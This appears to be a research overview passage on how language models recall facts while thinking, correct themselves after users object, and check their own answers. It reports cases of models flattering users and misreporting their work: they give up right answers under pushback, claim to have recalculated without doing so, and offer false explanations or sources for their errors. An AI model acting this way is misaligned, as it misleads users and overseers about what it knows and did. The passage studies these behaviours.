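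To test this, the researchers extracted the facts from each piece of thinking and removed any that restated the question or directly gave the answer. They then turned thinking off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. The model did considerably better with these than with meaningless text of about the same length. It did even better when thinking was on and the same list of facts replaced its own thinking. On EntityQuestions, this matched ordinary thinking while using far fewer tokens.

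In one case, the model was asked for the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it answered Jitari Malla. When it thought first, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list with thinking off. It still answered correctly, but when given meaningless text instead, it named the seventh king. From a list of the first nine kings, the model can also work out where to continue, so association alone doesn't explain the result. The model still had to recall the tenth name from memory.

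One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers removed only statements that linked the answer to the question. The right name could still appear elsewhere in the list, which might have helped the model recognise the answer rather than recall it. Thinking would still have helped in that case, since the model wrote the name itself, but the process would be closer to choosing among candidates than to priming.

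### False facts in the thinking

A model can also mislead itself by recalling false facts as it thinks. The researchers used Gemini with web search to check the facts in 100 samples of the model's thinking for each question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the recalled facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

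Hard questions could explain much of this difference, since they lead to both false facts and wrong answers. So the researchers compared samples of thinking about the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate without them and fitted a line. Its slope was about 0.85 in both collections, whereas a slope of 1 would have suggested no effect.

This suggests that false facts do some harm, but probably much less than the overall percentages imply. Some of these success rates came from as few as ten attempts, and random error in the rates without false facts would pull the slope below 1 even if false facts did no harm. The comparison also can't show that the false statement caused the wrong answer, because both could result from the same unlucky start. Still, the snowballing experiments are a reason to expect some causal effect.

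Keeping only the thinking that contained facts, all of them correct, would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This has limited practical use for simple questions, because a system that can check every intermediate fact on the web could usually look up the answer instead.

### Training a model to recall better

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming may not teach a model how to search its own memory. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, give the example of recalling Australia's capital. Going through the country's major cities and then thinking about purpose-built capitals might help a model reach Canberra.

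They first added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that already think before answering. This improved recall by an average of 0.8 percentage points on two collections of factual questions, but lowered mathematics scores for three of the four models. The gain is small, but it suggests the models weren't already thinking in the best way for recall.

Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with reinforcement learning on trivia questions. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, not on the quality of the thinking. The table shows the percentage of test questions the model answered correctly on TriviaQA, the collection used for training, and on three other collections.

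| Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.1 |

In these scores, an answer counts as correct if it contains the right name. When an exact match was required, the TriviaQA score rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that increase probably came from the model learning to write answers in the expected form.

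The smaller gains on other question sets suggest that part of the improvement was specific to trivia questions. The change on SimpleQA was too small to distinguish from chance. Rewarding right answers teaches a model few new facts by itself, so the rest of the improvement more likely came from better recall than from new knowledge. Training the model on its own successful reasoning helped less, raising the TriviaQA score to 63.8%.

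Training didn't make the thinking noticeably better. The average length of the thinking rose only from 94 to 107 tokens, and in many of the cases where training corrected a wrong answer, the model reached the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the best thinking for recall is whatever brings out the stored fact, which need not look like an argument to a human reader.

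## What has happened when a model corrects itself after being told it is wrong?

A user asks a model for the capital of Washington state, and the model answers "Seattle". When the user says this is wrong, the model apologises and answers "Olympia". The model may have checked its answer and found the mistake, but several other processes could produce the same reply.

### Five explanations

The second answer may just be a fresh draw. If the objection had no effect, the model would sample from the same distribution as before and answer "Olympia" 35% of the time. The redraw baseline is the chance that a fresh draw differs from the first answer, which is 45% after "Seattle". Fresh draws are most misleading when a model is usually right. After a wrong answer, a model that answers correctly 80% of the time will be right on 80% of fresh draws, so it will usually look as if it corrected itself.

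Drawing a second answer doesn't make such a model more accurate. If users asked it every question twice, 16% of its answers would change from wrong to correct (0.20 × 0.80) and another 16% from correct to wrong (0.80 × 0.20). Users mostly notice the wrong-to-correct changes, because they tend to object when they think an answer is wrong.

The model may instead rule out the answer the user rejected. If it drops Seattle and rescales the remaining probabilities to total 1, Olympia's probability rises from 35% to 0.35/0.45, or about 78%. In this case the model hasn't checked anything, and the only new information came from the user.

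If the user writes "No, it's Olympia", the model can copy that answer without having stored any knowledge of Washington's capital. A model that only copies would be just as likely to answer "Spokane" if the user had suggested that instead.

The model may also work the question out again, as it appears to, for example by redoing a sum or recalling where the state legislature meets.

Finally, the model may change its answer because the user objected, and happen to give the right one. With a yes-or-no question, the only alternative to a wrong answer is the right one.

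These explanations are easier to tell apart when a user objects to a right answer.

| Explanation | User rejects "Seattle" | User rejects "Olympia" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | Gives Olympia 35% of the time | Keeps Olympia 35% of the time |
| Elimination | Gives Olympia 78% of the time | Switches to Seattle 85% of the time |
| Adoption | Gives Olympia if the user named it | Gives whatever the user named |
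| Recomputation | Gives Olympia if the work is sound | Keeps Olympia if the work is sound |
| Yielding | Gives another answer, perhaps Olympia | Gives a wrong answer |

A model can have good reason to doubt its answer when a user objects, even before it looks for a mistake. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, and users object to 90% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The answers users object to are then wrong 69% of the time (0.18/0.26).

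### Early studies of pushback

In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2023) gave ten models classification questions and then challenged every answer, right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average. The share of answers they changed varied with the wording of the challenge, from 24% after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" to 57% after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

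All ten models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, which suggests that their changes weren't completely blind. GPT-4 gave up 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, yet its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a rule that explains this. Let *a* be the accuracy before the objection, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and *k* the share of right answers that it spoils. Challenging every answer then changes accuracy by

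(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

which is positive only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For GPT-4, *c* was at most 0.30, so the break-even accuracy was at most about 74%. GPT-4 started at 88% and had many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran a similar test on five assistants. After a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, so an apology from such a model is almost no evidence that its first answer was wrong.

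The researchers treated this as a form of sycophancy, or seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, and traced it partly to preference training. When people compared 15,000 pairs of responses, they were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, all else being equal. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses.

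Recent models still give up right answers. *Who Flips?* presented seven leading models with a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had answered multiple-choice questions correctly. The models changed their answers 17.5% to 97.3% of the time, depending on the model and the set-up.

### Objections with and without an answer

A message such as "No, it's Olympia" rejects one answer and supplies another. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated these two parts. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. Tran then continued the conversation in several ways from the same first answers.

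| The user's second message | Wrong to correct (of 81) | Correct to wrong (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is right | 2 | 8 |
| Says the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states the right one | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states another wrong one | 0 | 30 |

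(Most of the 15 correct-to-wrong changes after the user stated the right answer are scoring errors.)

Tran used greedy decoding, so none of these changes came from random sampling. When the user said only that the answer was wrong, the model corrected 15% of its wrong answers and gave up 60% of its right ones. Its accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%, so it seems to have been yielding to the user. The result also shows that elimination often fails, because it works only when the right answer is next in the model's ranking. If Qwen had ranked the right answer second as often as the Washington example suggests, and had dropped its first answer each time, it would have corrected far more than 12 wrong answers.

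When the user supplied the right answer, the model corrected most of its errors. It might have recognised the answer, as some models recognise answers they can't produce, or it might have copied it. Copying seems more likely, because Qwen accepted a plainly stated wrong answer almost as often (on 65% of the questions it had got right) as a plainly stated right one (on 70% of the questions it had got wrong).

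Phi-4, another open model, behaved differently. When the user said its answer was wrong and suggested another, it accepted the right answer on 50 of the roughly 60 questions it had missed, but accepted a wrong answer on only 8 of the roughly 140 it had answered correctly. Phi-4 may have recognised the right answers, but it was probably also less sure of its wrong answers, which could have made it more likely to accept any alternative. A fairer test would suggest a second wrong answer when the model's first answer was wrong and count how often the model accepts it.

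In every model Tran compared, from 3 to 14 billion parameters, stating the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. Rewording the messages in 27 everyday ways made little difference.

Errors that survived one repetition were hard to correct without supplying the answer. Of Qwen's 81 wrong answers, repeated asking had corrected only three by the tenth turn. Starting a new chat corrected none, as expected with greedy decoding, though with sampling it would have corrected some slips. When the user allowed Qwen to abstain, it abstained on 94% of the questions it had got wrong and 62% of those it had got right, so it had some information about which answers were doubtful even though it couldn't replace them.

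Even text from a search rarely helped unless it contained the answer. Across four models, a retrieved sentence corrected 67% to 76% of these persistent errors when it contained the right answer and at most 12% when it didn't. On questions the models had got right, sentences without the answer lowered accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) also found that naming an answer matters. When the user named one, the share of small open models' replies that matched the user's claim rose by 14 to 50 percentage points.

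Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, examined three open models to find what makes a model change its answer. They focused on attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When a user named an answer, a small group of heads carried it forward and biased the model's choice toward it. When the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten most influential heads were the same. Several of the others held information about the model's original answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer, much as a model would need to do to choose by elimination. They studied only cases where a model had moved from a right answer to a wrong one, so the same heads may not explain corrections.

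### Does the model's confidence change too?

If an objection changed what a model took to be true, different measures of its confidence should change together. Tran tracked four measures in the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. The first is stated confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that the model gives when asked. The second is likelihood, the average probability of the answer's tokens. The third is the output of a probe that Tran trained to detect correct first answers and then left unchanged for the rest of the conversation. The fourth is P(True) for the model's own answer.

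| The user's second message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states another wrong one | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states the right one | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user only asked again, accuracy barely changed, but stated confidence fell while the likelihood and the probe's score rose. The likelihood probably rose because words already in the context are easy for a model to predict.

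P(True) gives the clearest evidence about yielding. On questions where Qwen dropped a right answer for the wrong one the user named, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. Qwen therefore accepted an answer it would have rated as probably false if asked directly. After these challenges, P(True) still ranked right answers above wrong ones just as well as before, with an AUC of 0.86, so the information that separated the two had survived the change of answer.

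The probe was less reliable. Its score rose by 0.38 on wrong answers that Qwen repeated, and by 0.32 when Tran tested it on questions it hadn't seen in training. A measure of truth would rise when Qwen switched to the right answer and fall when Qwen gave one up, as the probe's score did, but it wouldn't rise when Qwen repeated a mistake. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps. After the user argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.65, so a probe that works on first answers may mislead researchers later in a conversation.

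Only some of these results hold for other models. The four measures also disagreed in four other models, but only Qwen2.5-7B consistently lowered its stated confidence. On new questions, the probe's rise for repeated errors appeared again in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not in the other four models tested. The findings are also exploratory, because neither of the hypotheses Tran registered in advance succeeded.

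### Room to work

The models in these trivia conversations answered in a few words and had little chance to reconsider. Lee tested another small model, Qwen3-4B, on multiple-choice questions and varied how long its reply could be after "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With a limit of 96 tokens, the model corrected 12% of its wrong answers and changed 8% of its right answers to wrong ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, those figures were 43% and 14%. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points with the shorter limit, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and rose by 5.7 points with the longer one.

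Guessing can't explain the result with long replies. Each question had four options, so a model that dropped every wrong answer and guessed among the other three would be right 33% of the time. Guessing also can't explain how the model kept 86% of its right answers.

When the model had to answer immediately, with no room for reasoning, its changes looked more like yielding. In this setting, Lee adjusted the model's hidden states to make it keep its right answers. It then gave up none of them, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. A single tendency to change answers seemed to produce both the corrections and the new errors. This link disappeared when the model wrote long replies, and a probe that detected which wrong answers it would correct no longer predicted which right answers it would give up.

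However, Qwen3-4B had given its first answers without any reasoning, so the long reply was its first chance to work on the question. The model might have corrected many of the same errors in an equally long reply without an objection, but Lee didn't test this.

### Removing the objection

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran a version of this control on eleven leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each test replayed the same question and earlier answer, followed by one line from the user and a request for a final answer. The control left out only the user's line. They measured the effect of each line by how much more often the model changed its answer when the line was included. They ran about 760,000 of these replays.

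The researchers asked the models to judge whether the narrator had acted wrongly in each of 240 short stories, and to solve arithmetic problems with known answers. They didn't designate a correct verdict for the stories. Nearly all the models ran without a separate thinking stage, though they could write out their work in their replies.

In the controls, where the user didn't object, the models tended to repeat their earlier answer, which was still in the context. On the hardest arithmetic problems used, three models changed at most 1.1% of their answers, although fresh draws would have differed 27% to 41% of the time. The redraw baseline is therefore a good estimate of how often answers change in a new chat, but it is usually too high for a continuing one.

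An objection can make a model abandon an answer it rarely gives. When the replayed verdict was one the model had rarely given, an opposing opinion made nine of ten models change it 33 to 77 points more often. Other user messages had similar effects, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna gave up about 39% of these rare verdicts even when the user agreed with them. Huang and Zhang interpret these changes mostly as a return to the model's usual answer. A model that is right 80% of the time and makes one mistake probably behaves the same way, keeping the mistake until the user says something and then returning to its usual answer.

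The models also responded differently to different objections. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38 points, but "I don't think your answer is right" raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. The rankings of ten models under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated, so no single rate describes how easily a model changes its verdict.

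GPT-6 Astra, which reasoned before answering, changed only 2 of 24,000 verdicts when researchers replayed its usual answers. The test had no correct verdicts to compare against, so we can't tell whether the model would also keep its wrong ones.

### One model recomputes and another gives way

The arithmetic problems make that distinction possible. In one, a program starts with two counters, *x* = 60 and *y* = 10. In each round, the program adds *y* to *x* if *x* is even and subtracts it if *x* is odd, then keeps only the remainder after dividing *x* by 139. It also raises *y* by one, resetting it to 6 when it passes 22. The question is whether *x* will be larger or smaller than 93.5 after 54 rounds. It will be 87, so the answer is "smaller".

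When a question has only two possible answers, a model that always changes its answer after an objection would correct every mistake. Huang and Zhang therefore measured how much more often a model changed wrong answers than right ones after an objection. They averaged the results separately for problems the model usually got right and problems it usually got wrong, then weighted the two averages equally. When a model simply returns to its usual answer, this looks like a correction in the first group and a new error in the second, so the effect should roughly cancel out.

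Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly corrected itself. It abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points after a fairly confident opposing opinion and by 65 points after "I don't think your answer is right". It wrote out at least three intermediate values in 15% of replies when there was no objection, but in 70% to 91% of replies to four of the six polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with these written steps ended with the right answer.

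Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in to the user. When the user expressed the same fairly confident opinion against its answer, it abandoned right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When its reply showed no work, it switched 98% of the time. In one case, it had correctly answered "smaller", though it had miscalculated *x* as 93. After the user disagreed, it said it would carefully recalculate all 54 rounds, but it showed none of them, gave *x* as 94, and switched to "larger".

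Models don't respond to every objection in the same way. After a bare "Are you sure?", Haiku gave up its wrong answers more often than its right ones. When the user claimed to be certain, Sonnet showed its working in only 43% of replies, though its changes still tended towards the correct answer.

The work a model writes out might also play no part in producing its answer, so the researchers planted complete derivations in Sonnet's earlier answer. Some were correct, and others contained one wrong round whose error carried through to the final value. After the two objections that named no answer, Sonnet corrected the faulty derivations in 57% and 38% of replies but abandoned the correct ones in only 6% and 4%. In a sample of Sonnet's replies to faulty derivations, 39% identified the bad round or gave its true value, and all of those ended with the right answer. None of Haiku's sampled replies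 identified the bad round or gave its true value. This is strong evidence that Sonnet checked some of the work.

Sonnet's correction rate was still 29 to 41 points lower when a wrong answer came with a detailed but faulty derivation than when the same answer was stated without any working.

### Why facts differ from calculations

The counter problem includes everything needed to solve it, so a model can return to 60 and 10 and repeat the rounds, each of which is easy. When Sonnet started over, every round it wrote out was correct in more than 98% of replies. Its errors came from stopping early and asserting a final value.

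A model can't work out from the question that Washington's capital is Olympia. If the user says only that Seattle is wrong, the model has to try again to recall the capital from its parameters. Thinking may help if the capital is stored there, but otherwise the model can only get the answer right by a lucky guess.

When a model corrects itself by redoing a calculation, the correction shows that it could solve the problem, though it may not have had the result when it first answered. Replacing Seattle with Olympia, when nobody has mentioned Olympia, shows only that the model gave Olympia some probability, perhaps just from a vague association.

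The difference between facts and calculations probably doesn't explain all of the contrast between these studies. Tran tested much weaker models than Sonnet and asked for short answers, which leave little room to calculate even if the model is able to. On school mathematics problems, "Try again" corrected only 10% of the errors that had survived one repetition, compared with 44% when the user supplied the answer.

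### "I misread the question"

After changing its answer, a model often explains what went wrong. It might write that it misread the question, or that it confused the capital with the largest city. It generates this explanation like any other text, from a context that now contains the wrong answer and the user's objection.

Sometimes a model's explanation of its mistake can't be true. Suppose a model gives Olympia a probability of 0.80 but sampling picks Seattle. The network processed the question exactly as it would have if sampling had picked Olympia, so a claim to have misread the question would be false. A model can also apologise for an error it never made. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user doubted this, it apologised and gave a new, wrong answer, India, which it attributed to official data.

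A model can give the right answer and still be wrong about how it got it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. It had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and to do addition in whatever way made its predictions accurate.

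*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) treats the answer and the explanation as separate computations. The network may contain information about why it gave an answer, but it won't necessarily use that information when it explains itself. It could instead construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone. We can't tell from a transcript which happened, because a model might use the real cause without mentioning it.

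Convincing self-criticism doesn't show that a model understands its error either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes 603 sessions in which six leading models tried to identify an answer written by a teenager, were told the correct answer and then explained their reasoning. They blamed the text or the set-up in only four sessions. But the model that described the relevant bias most fluently also showed it most strongly in its judgments.

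However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model tested, the model's explanation of one answer helped another model predict the first model's answers to similar questions. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Some explanations were still badly misleading. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, gave a reason for its choice in a dilemma about swerving to avoid pedestrians, then made a choice that contradicted that reason when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

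In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained each answer by editing the input in a way that should change the answer. The share of edits that worked was 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size.

Users can test the explanation "I misread the question" in a similar way. If the model says it mistook "capital" for "largest city", they can ask several times, in new chats, which city is the seat of Washington's state government, not just its largest city. If the model still answers "Seattle" about 55% of the time, misreading probably didn't cause the error.

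## Does asking a model to check its own answer make it more accurate?

Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises its answer without search results, test results or other new outside information. A program can prompt this by writing "Please check your answer" after every reply, which, unlike a user writing "that's wrong", gives the model no information about whether its answer is right. Intrinsic self-correction can catch mistakes, but it can also lead the model to replace right answers with wrong ones.

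### Early gains and the answer key

In 2023 Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model answers, criticises its answer and then rewrites it. They and others reported that such methods improved results. Later that year Jie Huang and colleagues replied with *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, which showed that models often failed to improve on reasoning problems without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), the main criticism of the early work was that some of the gains depended on using the correct answers to tell the model when it was wrong. Ryo Kamoi and colleagues concluded in a 2024 survey that unfair comparisons and impractical set-ups had made self-correction look better than it was, and that it helps mainly when reliable outside feedback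 is available.

An answer key makes a large difference because the model then revises only its wrong answers and can't lose any right ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, work out the result. If a model starts with accuracy *a* and corrects a share *r* of its remaining errors in each round, its accuracy after *t* rounds is

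1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>(1 − *a*).

A model that starts at 80% accuracy and corrects 30% of its remaining errors per round reaches 93% after three rounds and would approach 100% with more. It can improve this way without understanding its mistakes. On a test with four options per question, a model that chose an option it hadn't tried each time it was told it was wrong would get every question right after at most three corrections per question.

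### Weighing corrections against new errors

Without an answer key, the model has to reconsider its right answers too, so Lee's rule for a user who disputes every answer applies again. In terms of the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers corrected) and the harm rate (the share of right answers spoiled), it is:

change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate.

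Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and checking corrects 40% of its wrong answers but makes 5% of its right answers wrong. Checking adds 4 points to its accuracy (0.10 × 0.40) and removes 4.5 points (0.90 × 0.05), so its accuracy falls by half a point. With the same two rates, a model that started at 70% would gain 8.5 points.

The break-even accuracy at these rates is about 89% (0.40/0.45). Yang and colleagues show that accuracy also approaches this level if the model keeps checking and the rates stay the same, so a model that starts at 50% improves and one that starts at 90% gets slightly worse. Their predictions closely matched the results of five rounds of checking, though the rates could change over more rounds as fewer easy errors remain.

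In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted the errors that 29 open models corrected and the new ones they made when revising their answers on three tests. The tests were yes-or-no questions about a passage, school arithmetic problems, and questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on reading, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal claims. The table shows some of the results in percent, with the change in percentage points.

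| Model | Test | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Reading | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | −1.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Reading | 85.8 | 20.7 | 1.4 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Arithmetic | 79.5 | 48.1 | 4.2 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Causal claims | 66.6 | 40.1 | 3.3 | +11.2 |

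The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger model was much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, but its accuracy fell because it started with far more right answers. A change in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a model checks its work.

Zhang acknowledges that only two of the 82 combinations of model and test had records of individual answers to confirm the before-and-after results. The results for the rest depend on summary figures. Zhang also acknowledges that the combinations didn't all use the same prompts and length limits, and that the study included no leading commercial models.

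The wording of the request also matters. Zhang tried five instructions with 11 models on the reading test, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, while strong encouragement to switch added more new errors than corrections. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had found a similar trade-off in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. When they simply asked Llama3-8B each question again, it kept 91% of its right answers and corrected 29% of its wrong ones, averaged over three tests. A prompt that encouraged confidence changed these figures to 96% and 15%, and one that encouraged criticism changed them to 68% and 49%. On yes-or-no questions, the critical prompt led the model to keep 55% of its right answers and correct 62% of its wrong ones, compared with the 50% for both that tossing a coin would give.

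### A second chance at the format

Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 25.5 points looks less impressive given how low it started. In the 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, the older Llama3-8B got 71% of problems from the same arithmetic collection right. Qwen2.5-7B got 92% right in that study, but only 22% in Zhang's study before revision. The models can't have been that much worse at arithmetic in Zhang's study, so many of their first responses probably ran into a length limit or gave the answer in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Asking the model to check its answer then gives it another chance to write the answer properly.

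Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how much of the apparent self-correction comes from changes in format. They counted a change as a content change only if the program could read both the first and revised answers. If it could read only one, they attributed the change to format.

Qwen3.5-9B had the largest gain in the main tests, 14.5 points on multiple-choice exam questions, but 13.8 of those points came from questions on which the scoring program couldn't read the first answer. Gemma-4-12B gained between 0.5 and 4 points on three tests without changing any readable answer. Format can also make revision look harmful. Revision lowered Qwen3.5-4B's arithmetic score by 6.8 points with prompts that often led to cut-off responses, but raised it by 1 point with better prompts. Nearly all of both changes came from format.

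If an unreadable first answer was also wrong, the revision could be a real correction. To test this, the researchers kept the text each model had already written and forced it to end with a valid letter or number. This reduced the 14.5-point gain to 5.3 points. On tests where many first answers had been unreadable, forcing the format removed a median of 71% of the effect they had attributed to formatting. The rest may include some real corrections, although forcing an answer also gives the model another small chance to get it right.

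### More work or better judgement?

A model that checks its answer also does more work, and extra attempts can raise accuracy even if the model never finds a specific mistake. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether checking adds anything to extra attempts on mathematics problems. In one method, a model wrote eight solutions and the most common answer became its final answer. In the other, the model also put each solution through four rounds of reworking, criticism and correction before the most common answer was chosen. The added rounds raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one set of problems from 49.8% to 56.2%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 29.4% to 58.0%.

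The comparison matches the number of solutions but not the amount of computation. With four rounds of three steps, the model writes 13 texts for each solution instead of one, so the vote draws on 104 texts instead of 8. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the methods with equal computation. Adding more ordinary solutions to the vote might not have closed the gap, because voting stops improving once the leading answer is clear. But the criticism seems to have mattered little. When the researchers left it out and had Qwen2.5-1.5B correct its solutions directly, the model still reached 55.6%.

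The same uncertainty affects results from recent commercial models. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave 13 GPT, Grok and Gemini models a choice between four designs for a system that runs language models. The models could consult a simulator with a deliberate flaw, which changed the best design in half of the problems. Each model then reviewed its choice without feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 new errors in 174 attempts, a gain of 12 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 new errors, a gain of 1 point.

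During the review, the models could open files they had skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol had read the flawed part of the simulator in only 4% of its first attempts, but had done so by the end of 80% of conversations. Its corrections may therefore have come from reading more of the evidence. Hwang and colleagues note that they didn't test an independent second attempt or one with the same amount of extra computation.

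### When checking is easier than finding

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. In a logic puzzle called SAT, the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. One condition might be "A is true or B is false". With 20 variables there are more than a million combinations of values, but checking one takes only one pass through the list. If a condition fails, the model also learns which variables it might need to change.

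Stav and colleagues tested five models on such puzzles and on expert-level multiple-choice questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after the models checked their work.

| Model | Puzzles, before | Puzzles, after | Expert questions, before | Expert questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
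| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 13.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 | 100 | 34.2 | 35.4 |

(Gemini Pro was Gemini 3 Pro Preview for the puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the expert questions.)

All five models improved significantly on the puzzles. All five also scored higher on the expert questions, but only DeepSeek's and Flash Lite's gains were statistically significant.

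The changes suggest that the models checked their puzzle solutions rather than guessing again. Mistral Large corrected half of its wrong solutions and replaced only about 6% of its right ones with wrong ones. It solves a third of the puzzles, so a fresh attempt would probably have lost many more of the right solutions. On the expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept fewer than a quarter of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones, which looks more like guessing again. Its score still rose because it had so few right answers to lose.

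Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate the tasks in a broader reasoning benchmark by how easily someone could verify an answer. The gain from self-correction tended to be larger on tasks rated easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). On tasks that were hard to verify and needed little reasoning, such as recommending films, the gain was close to zero or negative.

A question about a state capital has no such list of conditions, so a model that checks "Seattle" has to rely on the same parameters that produced it. Checking can still help a little, because the P(True) results suggest that a model may recognise a wrong answer when it judges one directly. In the study by Chen, Qu and Wang, short trivia questions were one of the few cases where revision improved the content of answers. Qwen3.5-4B gained 3 points, but Qwen3.5-9B gained less than 1 point even though it changed about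 19% of its readable answers. Some of those changes may only have been in wording.

### Knowing which answers to doubt

Checking would do less harm if models reconsidered only their doubtful answers. That requires a measure of doubt that tracks accuracy. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large models could be fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer.

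A calibrated model's probabilities can show that its answer is doubtful without pointing to a better one. Suppose such a model, asked for the capital of Washington State, gives Seattle a probability of 0.55 and Olympia 0.35. Over many questions like this, its first choice would be right 55% of the time and its second only 35%, so switching would make it less accurate. Unless more thinking changes the probabilities, it would do better to search the web or say that it isn't sure.

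*Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, a research report on the forum LessWrong, tested whether models can act on such doubts. A model could answer each question or hand it to a teammate whose ability it had seen earlier. If it handed over the right questions, the team would score higher than the model did alone. Eight of 11 models achieved a higher team score on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on short factual questions.

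The format explained much of the difference. When the researchers turned the factual questions into multiple-choice ones, several models that had failed succeeded, perhaps because they could recognise the right answer among the options. Some models had also failed on the short questions because they passed on too many or too few, even though they could predict to some extent which ones they would get right. A measure that allows for this showed that most models could do so in both formats. But the correlation between a model's decision to answer and whether it had been right in an earlier test never exceeded 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. Even this may overstate the ability, because a model can also use clues such as the length of a question.

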